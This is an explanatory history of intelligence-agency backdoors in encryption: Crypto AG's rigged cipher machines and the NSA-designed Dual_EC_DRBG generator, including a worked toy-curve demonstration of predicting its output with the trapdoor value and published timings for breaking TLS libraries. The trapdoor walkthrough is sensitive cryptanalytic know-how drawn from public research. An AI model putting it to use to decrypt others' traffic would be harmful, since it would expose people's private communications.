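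Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in 1978, also broke the HC-500 algorithm and went on to design ciphers that the NSA could not break. One of them was used in the HC-740, a data encryptor. By the time the NSA had a weakened chip ready, production was too far along to stop, and the company shipped 50 secure machines. The agencies accepted this because the buyers were banks.

When engineers made such discoveries, managers overruled them. Spörndli later confirmed that his manager had told him several times to replace an algorithm of his own with a clearly weaker one from the NSA. Oskar Stürzinger, a former director, supported the story in a 2008 interview. The engineers could see that the substitutes were worse, and many became suspicious, but they could not prove who had ordered the changes or why.

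The agencies eventually found a better mathematician in Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor who joined Crypto AG as scientific adviser around 1980, knowing he would be weakening its algorithms. His colleagues respected him, which made it easier to justify rewriting their work, although he still found this the hardest part of the job. Spörndli's discovery had in effect shown the agencies that the next backdoor would have to withstand the known-text attack. In 1981 Widman replaced the HC-500 algorithm with one that withstood an advanced version of that attack but that the NSA could break as easily as before.

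### Customers who complained

By 1976 two customers, Italy and Egypt, had noticed the weakness in the H-460 and demanded an explanation. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted new logic, different for each country, which the NSA could still break with more effort. Each board was a hand-wired tangle that was hard to trace. Because the versions differed, a customer also couldn't use what it knew about its own machine to read its neighbours' messages.

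In June 1979 Argentina's navy discovered the HC-500 weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The military government was murdering its opponents by throwing them out of aircraft, and Wagner was afraid he would be killed the same way. He immediately offered the NSA's fix. The Argentines accepted it, but they also wanted help attacking neighbouring countries' messages and a promise that Crypto AG would not warn those countries.

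Three years later, after losing the Falklands War, Argentina learned that American and British intelligence had broken its systems. Widman went to Buenos Aires and admitted that the enemy had broken the voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from the American firm Datotek, because their analogue technology was notoriously insecure. He then bluffed, saying the digital HC-500 machines were absolutely safe. The true admission made the bluff easier to believe, and Argentina kept buying.

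These customers were skilled enough to find some weaknesses. They reported these and received machines without them. But the NSA had designed the replacements after learning what the customers could do. A statistical test can find only the patterns it was built to detect, and experts examining a circuit can rule out only the attacks they know. If the designer of a weakness is better at codebreaking than the tester, neither method is likely to find it. Finding a weakness also did not show that it was deliberate, because a backdoor looks much like an honest mistake.

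Widman could also use a customer's questions to judge how much it knew. Egypt kept complaining after its machines had been updated, but when he pressed its experts, they criticised features unrelated to security. He concluded that they were guessing.

Some outsiders broke the machines without being in on the secret, and they probably included adversaries of the West. Crypto Museum thinks it likely that Cuba could read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in 1988 Cuba gave its analysis and decryption software to East Germany's Stasi.

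Iran's case shows how hard it was to interpret a leak. In 1986 President Reagan ordered the bombing of Libya, citing direct and irrefutable evidence that it was behind an attack on a Berlin discotheque. Der Spiegel (1996) noted that American agencies could apparently read messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. The Iranians, who used the same supplier, questioned the salesman Hans Bühler about the rumours and went on buying. Mistakes by their own clerks could also explain a leak. Iraq, with help from the Soviet KGB, had broken Iran's T-450 traffic because the Iranians sent several messages on the same key.

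### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran arrested Bühler during an ordinary sales trip to Tehran in March 1992. *Operation Rubicon* (2020), by the Warwick University intelligence researchers Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, links the arrest to Iran's growing suspicion of the machines. Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* concludes, as the CIA did, that Iran probably seized him to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss were holding over the murder of a former prime minister. Iran charged him with spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol, but never mentioned rigged equipment. This favours the prisoner-exchange explanation, though it does not rule out suspicion of the machines.

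His release did the operation more harm. Bühler came home in January 1993, after nine months of interrogation, and at the airport a journalist suggested to him that something was wrong with the machines and slipped a telephone number into his pocket. Crypto AG fired Bühler in March, once more against the agencies' wishes. A week later he called the number and reached Frutiger.

Frutiger made his own complaint to the Swiss justice ministry after losing his job in 1977. The head of the federal police quietly had some of the equipment examined. The examiners found that the algorithms were not what they should have been, but the evidence was too weak for a court case. This was probably an outside body's best chance to expose the operation, and it came 43 years before the public learned of it.

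Bühler now went to the police as well, and they contacted Swiss military intelligence. An official there told the CIA he could ensure that any inquiry would "show no manipulation of the gear". He said that if the police consulted mathematicians at ETH, the federal technical university in Zurich, he could handle four of the five likely candidates. The story appears to come from the CIA's side, and the CIA's history is unreliable about Switzerland. But the GPDel found that Swiss foreign intelligence knew about the machines by late 1993, which makes the story more credible.

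In March 1994 a book by the journalist Res Strehle and programmes on Swiss and Austrian television made the accusations public. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner as chief executive, denied them on air. He argued that the German and Swiss governments were customers and would never buy equipment that they had rigged. Both governments were customers, but they could buy the secure versions.

The police opened another inquiry. Their main witness, Frutiger, performed badly. He spoke of interventions by NSA and German experts but had no documents, then denied being the disguised figure in the television interview. An engineer who had spent 27 years at the company claimed to have proof that the MCC-314 was rigged, but said a confidentiality agreement prevented him from producing it. On 20 December 1994 the police chief reported that there were no grounds for continuing. The Swiss authorities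 refused journalists' requests for the findings.

A court might have resolved the matter when Crypto AG sued Bühler, hoping to exhaust him. In July 1995 the judges ruled that both sides had to prove their case, so the company would have had to show that no Western intelligence service had ever manipulated its machines. Bühler then breached a court order by giving an interview to an American reporter, which allowed the company to settle instead. Under the settlement he withdrew his accusation and agreed to pay 100,000 Swiss francs each time he spoke to the press. He died in July 2018, before the full story came out.

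### Newspaper reports and later warnings

The reporter was Scott Shane of the *Baltimore Sun*. On 10 December 1995, he and Tom Bowman published the minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola, which are relevant to Frutiger's story. The attendees included Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer who also visited Crypto AG's factory as a supposed consultant. The document was genuine, and a reader who followed up the names would have been close to the truth. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a message to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, reports that the company issued a two-page statement dismissing the reports as "pure invention" and "old hearsay" dating back 25 years or more, which is about when the CIA and BND bought the company.

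Some later reports were easier to dismiss because they got the mechanism wrong. In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that the machines sent the secret key along with each message. This was true only of the CSE-280, so a customer who searched other machines' messages for a hidden key would have found nothing and felt reassured. Crypto Museum considers the rest of his article accurate.

Even specialists remained uncertain for years. In *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, Schneier (2008) recommended an article that laid out the evidence, but he added that "we don't know the truth here". In 2014 the NSA released more than 7,600 of Friedman's papers. Crypto Museum's *The Gentleman's Agreement* reconstructs the early deal from them, but the papers were heavily redacted and did not reveal who owned the company.

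### Why customers stayed

A government that distrusted Crypto AG might find that intelligence agencies also influenced its next supplier. Crypto Museum puts the company's share of the world market in the 1970s at 80 to 90 percent, and lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western intelligence controlled to some degree. When Egypt finally switched, it chose Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm under the BND's influence. The extent of that influence is unclear because most Mils equipment used one-time keys. When Chile threatened to buy from Datotek, Widman, who could count on the NSA's backing, told the Chileans that Datotek would never get an export licence. He then offered them an algorithm of their own, and they stayed with Crypto AG.

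Gretag was a real alternative to Crypto AG, and Libya bought from it. Crypto AG responded by cutting prices and smearing Gretag's machines, which were highly secure. A foreign ministry that could not evaluate either company's algorithms would have heard rumours about both.

By the late 1980s the NSA knew its advantage was shrinking. University researchers had begun publishing work on cryptography, and foreign governments were learning from it, so it was becoming harder to design a weakness that outside experts would miss. Some customers also stopped relying on foreign suppliers. Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi business when Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own machines.

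## Dual_EC_DRBG: how the random number generator works and who can predict it

The NSA proposed Dual_EC_DRBG (short for "dual elliptic curve deterministic random bit generator"), and NIST approved it in 2006. NIST published the whole algorithm, whereas a Crypto AG customer who wanted to know how a machine worked had to open it and trace the wiring. Even so, whoever chose two of the algorithm's constants may be able to predict its output, and nobody else can tell from the constants whether they can. Such a trapdoor depends on arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve.

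### Points on an elliptic curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as

y² = x³ + 2x + 2 mod 17,

plus one extra point that acts as zero. Only remainders after division by 17 count. The pair (5, 1) is on this curve, because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1. If (x, y) is on the curve then so is (x, −y), since squaring removes the sign. The x-coordinate therefore determines a point except for a choice between two values of y.

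Brown and Gjøsteen's *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90* describes the rule for adding two points (SP 800-90 is the NIST document that contains the generator). The line through the two points meets the curve at a third point, and reversing the sign of that point's y gives the sum. When a point is added to itself, the tangent at that point replaces the line. On the toy curve, (5, 1) + (5, 1) = (6, 3). The line through (5, 1) and (6, 3) has slope 2 and meets the curve again at (10, 11), so their sum is (10, −11), which is the same as (10, 6).

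Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it, so 3 × (5, 1) = (10, 6). This is quick even for enormous numbers, because repeated doubling makes it possible to multiply by a 256-bit number in a few hundred steps.

The reverse problem, called the discrete logarithm problem, is to find the number d for which P = dQ, given the points Q and P. On the toy curve, you can solve it by listing the multiples of Q until you reach P. Dual_EC_DRBG normally uses a curve called P-256, which has about 2^256 points. The best general methods known before 2026 need about 2^128 steps on that curve, which is as infeasible as trying every 128-bit key.

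### The generator and the trapdoor value

The NIST standard fixes the curve and two points on it, P and Q. The generator also has a secret state, a 256-bit number s, which starts as a random seed s₀. In each round it computes a new state and then an output:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

Here x( ) is the x-coordinate of a point. The generator drops the top two bytes of r₁ and outputs the other 30. The next round uses s₁ in place of s₀.

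An eavesdropper who sees r₁ can nearly reconstruct the point s₁Q. But the next state comes from s₁P, and if P and Q are unrelated, there should be no feasible way to get from one point to the other. Now suppose the eavesdropper knows the trapdoor value d, for which P = dQ. Then

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P,

and the x-coordinate of s₁P is the next state, s₂. A single multiplication has turned an output into the state, and from there the eavesdropper can run the generator forward and get every later output. Running it backward is still infeasible, because recovering s₁ from s₂ needs a discrete logarithm even for someone who knows d.

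Shumow and Ferguson, who both worked for Microsoft, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007.

It is easy to follow on the toy curve if nothing is dropped from the output. Let Q = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are as follows.

| 1Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

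The next nine are the same points in reverse order with the sign of y changed, so 10Q is (7, 11) and 16Q is (10, 11). Then 19Q is the zero point and the sequence starts again.

Let the trapdoor value be d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6), and let the seed be s₀ = 2. The generator computes 2P = 6Q = (16, 13), and its new state is 16. It then computes 16Q = (10, 11) and outputs 10.

The attacker sees only the 10. Putting x = 10 into the curve's equation gives y² = 2, so y is 6 or 11, and the point was either (10, 6) or (10, 11). Multiplying these by 3 gives (7, 6) and (7, 11). The x-coordinate is 7 either way, so the attacker doesn't need to know which point was right. This matches the generator's next state, and its next output is the x-coordinate of 7Q, which is 0. The attacker can then predict the following outputs, 16 and 9.

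Planting such a trapdoor is no harder. In the real standard, P is the usual base point of the curve, so the designer could choose only Q. A toy designer who had to keep P = (10, 6) could pick a secret number, say 13, and publish Q = 13P = (5, 1). The trapdoor value is then 3, which undoes multiplication by 13 because the points repeat every 19 steps and 3 × 13 = 39 is one more than 2 × 19.

### The two missing bytes

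In the full-size generator, the attacker has to guess the two dropped bytes, which have 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. About half of these give an x-coordinate that matches no point on the curve, leaving some 32,000 candidates. The attacker multiplies each candidate point by d, computes the output that would follow, and compares it with the generator's actual next output.

Shumow and Ferguson tested this on P-256, using a Q they chose themselves. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They used 30 bytes to find candidate states and two to check them. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, expected one or two candidates to survive such a check, and never saw more than three. They also timed an earlier demonstration by the programmer Aris Adamantiadis, which took about 18.5 seconds on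 one processor core, compared with 3.7 seconds for their own code.

The attack would have failed if the generator had dropped more of the x-coordinate. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that an attacker needs to see at least about 26 bytes, which leaves six to guess, or 2^48 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half of the x-coordinate, which would leave 2^128 possibilities. They also suggested generating a new random Q for every copy of the generator, so that nobody would know the matching d.

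### The bias in the output

Dropping only two bytes also makes some outputs more likely than others, a flaw unrelated to d. The two missing bytes can take 65,536 values. About half of these give a valid x-coordinate, and each valid x-coordinate belongs to two points on the curve, so a 30-byte string corresponds to about 65,536 points on average. This count varies from string to string with a standard deviation of about 256, and strings with more points come up more often. The average count for the strings that the generator actually produces is therefore slightly higher, by 256²/65,536, or 1.

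Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006), in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*, generated 1.32 million blocks of output and found an average count of 65,537.0, which they used to distinguish the generator's output from truly random bits. Their test is right 50.08 percent of the time with one block and about 55 percent of the time with 4,000. Analysing that many blocks took two and a half hours on an ordinary PC. Kristian Gjøsteen had independently found a way to predict the generator's next bit with an advantage of 0.0011 over guessing.

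Experts disagree about how much this matters. Brown and Gjøsteen estimate the gap between the generator's output and true randomness as

1/√(2π × 2^k),

where k is the number of bits dropped. For k = 16 this is about 1/641. They argue that it does little harm if the output is used to make keys, because an attacker still cannot guess a key, but that it rules the generator out for encrypting messages directly as a keystream. Green (2013), in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, considers a bias of this size disqualifying for any cryptographic generator, and finds it baffling that NIST and the NSA let it through when outside academics found it within months. The practical harm probably was small, as Brown and Gjøsteen argue, but Green's puzzle remains.

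Dropping 128 bits instead of 16 would have shrunk the bias to less than one part in 10^19, but it would also have made the trapdoor useless, so a designer who wanted to use the trapdoor had a reason to accept the bias. Carelessness would also explain the choice to drop only 16 bits. So would a wish for speed, because a generator that releases fewer bits per round has to run more rounds.

The bias and the trapdoor are also easy to confuse. Anyone with a PC can detect the bias, but no statistical test on the output will reveal whether somebody knows d. Replacing Q with a random point would remove the trapdoor but not change the bias.

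### Breaking web connections with a known d

An eavesdropper can use the trapdoor only after seeing some raw output, and it was not obvious that real products would reveal enough of it. Checkoway and colleagues tested this in 2014 on TLS, the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with "https". When a browser connects, the server sends it two unencrypted values: a session ID of up to 32 bytes and a "server random" that includes 28 random bytes. The server also picks a secret number, from which the two sides derive the keys for the connection. If all three values come from Dual_EC_DRBG, an eavesdropper who knows d can use the two unencrypted ones to find the generator's state, and then compute the secret number.

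The researchers did not know d for the standard's points, so they picked a random number e, computed a new point Q′ = eP, and substituted it for Q in four widely used software libraries. Two were the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, which both used Dual_EC_DRBG by default. The others were Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows, and a version of the free library OpenSSL. The researchers then recorded connections and attacked them with a cluster of 16 processors.

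| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | two bytes, and where a full block of output starts | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | four bytes | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | four bytes | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with a single connection | two bytes, and four more that are partly known | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, with process number and counter known | two bytes and the time in microseconds | 0.02 minutes |
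| OpenSSL, with counter known | the above and the process number | 83 minutes |
| OpenSSL, with k bits of the counter unknown | all of the above | 2^k × 83 minutes |

The differences come from harmless-looking programming decisions. BSAFE for C saved leftover random bytes for the next request, so the session ID and the server random together always contained a complete 30-byte block. The Java version did not fill its session ID with fresh random bytes, so the attacker had only the 28 bytes of the server random. SChannel generated its secret number before the server random, so the attacker had to use either an earlier connection or the session ID, part of which SChannel had altered.

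OpenSSL was much harder to attack in some conditions because it mixed additional input into the state before every request: the time in seconds and microseconds, a counter and the process ID. TLS reveals the seconds, but the attacker has to guess the rest. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the work, so with ten unknown bits the attack could take 59 days on the same cluster. But an attacker who has broken one connection knows the counter and process ID, which makes the next connection easy to break.

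Additional input could have stopped the attack altogether under the original rules. In the 2006 version of the standard, the generator combined the old state s with a scrambled form of the input, H, before computing the new state:

s′ = x((s ⊕ H)P),

where ⊕ is a way of combining two strings of bits. Someone who knows d can get from the output point sQ to sP, but not to (s ⊕ H)P, even if H is known. In March 2007 NIST added one more update at the end of each request, replacing s with x(sP). The attacker can compute this new state from sP, and then only has to guess H. The official purpose was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the change as a repair to the back door, and point out that there was a simpler and more efficient way to achieve the official purpose. None of the attacks in the TLS experiment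 depended on this change. OpenSSL's session ID happened to be two bytes longer than a block, which was enough to give the attacker the state under either version.

OpenSSL's certified version of Dual_EC_DRBG did not work, even though the library had passed FIPS validation. A faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started, but the fault did not occur in test mode, so the tests never caught it. Checkoway and colleagues repaired the fault before attacking the library, and they suspect that nobody had ever run the original successfully.

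Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's protective branch, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the output in practice. "No one has done it yet," he added. Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. George had a point that the attack was harder than people assumed, and the researchers call the basic version highly oversimplified. But they could break every library they tested once it was actually running Dual_EC_DRBG.

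The attacks also typically cost between $0.00001 and $1 in electricity, except against OpenSSL. They work on connections recorded years earlier. If the server signs its messages with a common type of signature (DSA or its elliptic-curve version), decrypting a single connection also reveals the long-term signing key, and the attacker can then impersonate the server.

The number of exposed connections is much less clear. The researchers scanned the internet and received usable replies from 21.8 million servers, of which only 720 showed signs of BSAFE for Java. BSAFE for C leaves no such signs by default, so the scan could not count the servers using it. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run SChannel, but Windows uses a different generator unless someone changes the setting.

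The researchers also found that BSAFE for Java contained code for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that makes both sides send longer random values. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA wrote the proposal in 2008 at the request of the US Defense Department. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that Extended Random would cut the work of a typical attack from 2^31 steps to 2^15, and they could find no good security reason for the longer values. RSA had switched the code off in the version the researchers examined, and they found no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with it on.

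### Who knows the trapdoor value

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that anyone knows d for the standard's own P and Q. Such a d must exist, because the number of points on P-256 is prime, so every point is a multiple of every other. The designer may have computed Q from a secret number and then either kept or destroyed that number. The designer could also have derived Q from a published phrase with a scrambling function, in which case not even the designer would know d. NIST's document did not explain where Q came from, and Q would look the same in all three cases.

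A designer who chose Q in private cannot prove that they don't know d, although anyone who does know d can prove it by publishing the value, since checking that P = dQ takes one multiplication. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that knowing a single discrete logarithm was enough to predict the generator, and that the designer might already know it. They wrote that they were not accusing NIST of putting in a back door on purpose.

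The mathematical case for the generator also required users to trust that the standard's Q was random. Dual_EC_DRBG is at least a hundred times slower than the alternatives, and Green argues that only a proof of security would have justified accepting this, which NIST did not supply. Brown and Gjøsteen later proved that the points the generator computes look random, provided that certain problems are hard and Q is itself random. They noted that someone who knew d could recover the secret state.

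Dual_EC_DRBG comes closer to "nobody but us" than Crypto AG's machines did. A good enough analyst could break the machines, and Cuba's probably did, but even an analyst who fully understands the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG cannot use it without d. The exclusivity lasts only as long as discrete logarithms stay hard, nobody steals d, and nobody replaces Q with another point, as an intruder later did in Juniper's firewalls, which used a Q of Juniper's own. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI models have found a major vulnerability in elliptic curve cryptography, which makes a practical break of 256-bit curves look less remote. Such a break would let anyone who could carry it out use the trapdoor. They would have to compute d only once, because every product with the standard's points has the same d, and they could then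 use it on traffic they had recorded years before.

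## Dual_EC_DRBG: how it became a standard and why it was withdrawn

The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG and supplied the points P and Q, so if anyone knows the trapdoor value d, it is probably the NSA. The committee that drafted the first standard learned in 2005 how such a trapdoor would work. Three standards bodies approved the generator anyway, and NIST kept it on its approved list until newspapers described leaked NSA documents in September 2013.

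### Three standards from one draft

Work on X9.82, a planned standard for random number generation, began in 1998 in X9, a banking standards committee within the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) system. It made little progress for about five years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined the project in 2003. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, he recalls that the project eventually became mainly a NIST and NSA effort, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. NIST provided the editor and two of the generators. The NSA provided two more, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

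Few academics could follow this process. X9 did not make its drafts public, ANSI charges for its finished standards, and Kostyuk and Landau note that membership costs too much for most universities. Kelsey later admitted that the "public review" of ANSI standards was "not very public".

Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, was well into drafting its own standard, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved ISO's draft. Bernstein and colleagues obtained the more than 150 comments and found that most asked for small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It offered a 153-page replacement, taken from X9.82, that included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. The American delegation conceded that X9.82 had not been approved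 and still needed work, but ISO accepted the replacement.

NIST started its own document, SP 800-90, in 2005. Kelsey's reasons for the move were sensible: X9 was slow, academics could not comment on its drafts, and its standards did not suit FIPS validation. But NIST carried over X9's text almost unchanged.

| Body | Who takes part | Dual_EC_DRBG enters the draft | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X9 (ANSI) | paying members, mostly companies and agencies | 2003 | 2007 |
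| ISO | national standards bodies | 2003 | 2005 |
| NIST | its own staff, the NSA and public commenters | 2005 | June 2006 |

ISO therefore approved the generator first, from an American draft that its sponsors called unfinished, and X9 approved it last. All three groups that standardized the generator worked from one text, and the NSA had supplied the crucial part. A software company that saw the generator in three standards might reasonably have assumed that three groups of experts had examined it.

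Kostyuk and Landau call it clever of the NSA to begin with ANSI and ISO, where academics would not see the algorithm early. Starting there did have that effect, but the route alone is weak evidence of a plan, because X9 had started work years before and NIST often built on other bodies' standards.

### Why NIST relied on the NSA

In 2014 NIST asked an outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had gone wrong. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes individual reports by a panel of experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, found that NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it wrote SP 800-90. The staff were short of time and concentrated on the generators they understood.

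Kelsey's notes in a draft of X9.82 confirm this. In a passage on generators such as Dual_EC_DRBG, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from another mathematician or "one of the NSA guys", who were colleagues of the algorithm's designers. A page later, after explaining why a cautious designer might choose Dual_EC_DRBG, he added, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

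NIST also had a formal reason to avoid a dispute with the NSA. Under a 1989 memorandum between them, either agency could refer a disagreement about a security technique to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until they or the president had settled it. Felten thinks that an effective NSA veto over NIST's standards would have been improper and perhaps unlawful. He doesn't claim that the NSA invoked the memorandum over Dual_EC_DRBG, and the NSA may not have needed to.

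NIST held a public workshop on random number generation in July 2004. Several NSA employees attended, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator. Johnson acknowledged that it was slow but argued that it gave "increased assurance". NIST posted the X9.82 draft before the workshop with ANSI's special permission, and took it down afterwards. None of the workshop papers named the algorithm's designer. SP 800-90 later listed two authors, Kelsey and his NIST colleague Elaine Barker, and mentioned the NSA only in the acknowledgements. Outside researchers who saw the generator in those years had no clear sign that it came from a signals intelligence agency.

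Three months after the workshop, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who holds that private key can calculate d from it. Johnson added that Q could also have been generated in a way that left nobody knowing the key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

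### The warnings of 2005 and the NSA's answer

By January 2005, two other members of the X9 group, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had worked out the whole trapdoor. Both worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that held many patents on elliptic curve cryptography. They filed a provisional patent application and pointed out that web encryption would reveal enough output for someone to use the trapdoor.

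Certicom wanted to patent the use of the trapdoor and ways of preventing it. The application calls the secret an "escrow key", which a company could hold as a backup or trusted officials could use for law enforcement. To prevent the trapdoor, Brown and Vanstone proposed deriving Q from an arbitrary string with a scrambling function, the kind of method that Johnson was not supposed to discuss. They also proposed discarding about half of each output.

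Certicom never drew attention to the patent application, which appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard. Brown said much later that he had tried to make the possible trapdoor known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He said he had expected NIST to withdraw the points once others publicised the problem. But few people look for security warnings in patent applications, and a company hoping to earn money from the trapdoor was poorly placed to campaign against it.

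The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department in spring 2005 to ask whether it should be kept secret, and the department advised in February 2006 that it need not be. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by April 2005 at the latest. That inference is reasonable because the NSA is part of the department, but the first response under the NSA's own name dates from April 2007.

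Kelsey recalls that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the attack directly to X9 in 2005, two years before his public talk with Dan Shumow. The NSA replied that it had generated the points P and Q "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices using these points to qualify for FIPS validation, and that it thought it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own.

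The claim that the points were generated securely did not address the problem, because a designer could have securely generated them from a secret number and kept that number. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of the 2014 panel, acknowledged that the statement might be literally true but saw no clear justification for the secrecy, since there were secure methods that the NSA could have published.

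The request about existing devices was more substantial. NIST later told the panel that it had kept the algorithm mostly unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it, and Kelsey adds that at least one vendor had implemented it with the original points. But NIST could have met that request without recommending the NSA's points to everyone else. Bernstein and colleagues point out that it could have verifiably generated a new Q, made it the default, and kept the old Q as an option for existing devices. Felten suggests that NIST could have chosen the new points at a public ceremony.

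NIST instead added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, then advised against doing so. *The basic back door* (2014), a page on the Project Bullrun website run by Bernstein and colleagues, quotes the advice to keep the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". Any product seeking FIPS validation had to use them. The NSA's concession was therefore nearly useless to a company that wanted to sell to the US government, because it could not remove the possible trapdoor and still obtain validation. According to Wikipedia's article *Dual_EC_DRBG*, OpenSSL's developers knew of the danger and would have preferred their own points, but they used the NSA's because they needed validation. Kelsey knew of nobody who had ever used their own points.

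NIST's staff have since explained their error. They asked themselves whether they thought the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The first question required them to judge the NSA's honesty, and they trusted their colleagues there. Kelsey recalls in his slides that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". They could have answered the second question with mathematics that Certicom and Ferguson had already supplied.

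The way the standard was drafted made the problems with Dual_EC_DRBG easier to overlook. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, adds that the drafters were insular, ignored or played down outside comments, and had a champion of Dual_EC_DRBG among them. Felten observes that committees that work by compromise often accept a proposal when one member is determined to have it and the rest think it harmless. Including Dual_EC_DRBG probably did look harmless, because it was so slow and users could choose one of the other three generators instead.

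### The bias papers, approval and the talk of 2007

NIST published its draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. Gjøsteen sent his paper on the generator's bias in March 2006, after the deadline, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko followed in May. NIST acted on other late comments, including some that Johnson sent on 31 March, and was still editing the document in May, so the deadline doesn't explain why it left the bias in place.

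According to Felten, the NSA told NIST that the bias did not need fixing, and NIST accepted this. The obvious fix, discarding more of each output, would also have made the trapdoor impractical. Nobody outside the drafting groups could have seen this connection, because the trapdoor was not yet public. But NIST knew about both the bias and the trapdoor, and in June 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, with the bias, as one of its four generators.

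Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 made the trapdoor widely known among cryptographers. In November, Bruce Schneier advised *Wired* readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers".

NIST was unlikely to obtain proof that the trapdoor was real, because only the holder of d could supply it, and that organisation would have every reason to keep it secret. By asking for this proof before acting, NIST in effect left the decision to the holder of d.

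Companies kept submitting products with Dual_EC_DRBG for validation, although many cryptographers assumed the algorithm had been abandoned. By 2014, more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included it. NIST cautioned that this did not mean it was widely used, since most of the modules also offered other generators. A product's default generator therefore mattered more than the list of algorithms it supported.

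### RSA's default and the reported $10 million

RSA Security made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in its BSAFE library in 2004, two years before NIST approved the algorithm. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the "preferred, or default, method" in BSAFE.

Two days later, RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products, and said that it had never hidden its relationship with the NSA. It did not deny taking the money or making the change, both of which it could have done without knowing that the generator was flawed. Some news organisations, including the BBC, nevertheless reported that RSA had denied the deal.

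*The strange story of “Extended Random”*, a post on Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, allows that RSA may have chosen the generator innocently because it was a NIST standard. That could explain why RSA kept it as the default after 2006, but not why RSA adopted it in 2004, when the only public version was a draft. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, gave a fuller defence in February 2014. He said RSA had relied on guidance from NIST and the NSA because it was earning less from encryption and had stopped leading research in the field. He implied that the company had seen no merit in the critical papers of 2006 and 2007 until NIST changed its advice.

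This is plausible for 2004, when Certicom had not yet filed its application and nobody had published an attack, but less plausible for later years. Three RSA employees belonged to the X9 group that discussed the trapdoor, although they may not have attended the meeting or told the people in charge of BSAFE. From August 2007, anyone at the company could have read Shumow and Ferguson's slides. RSA kept Dual_EC_DRBG as the default for six more years. On 19 September 2013, a week after NIST's warning, it told customers to stop using the algorithm.

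RSA's adoption may also have helped the algorithm through the standards process. Kelsey does not name the vendor whose existing product made the group reluctant to replace the points. If it was RSA, and if Reuters was right about the payment, the NSA helped create the installed base that later became a reason to keep the NSA's points. No public document confirms this connection.

### The documents of September 2013

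On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA efforts against encryption, using documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Their reports contained two kinds of evidence about standards, which later accounts often merge.

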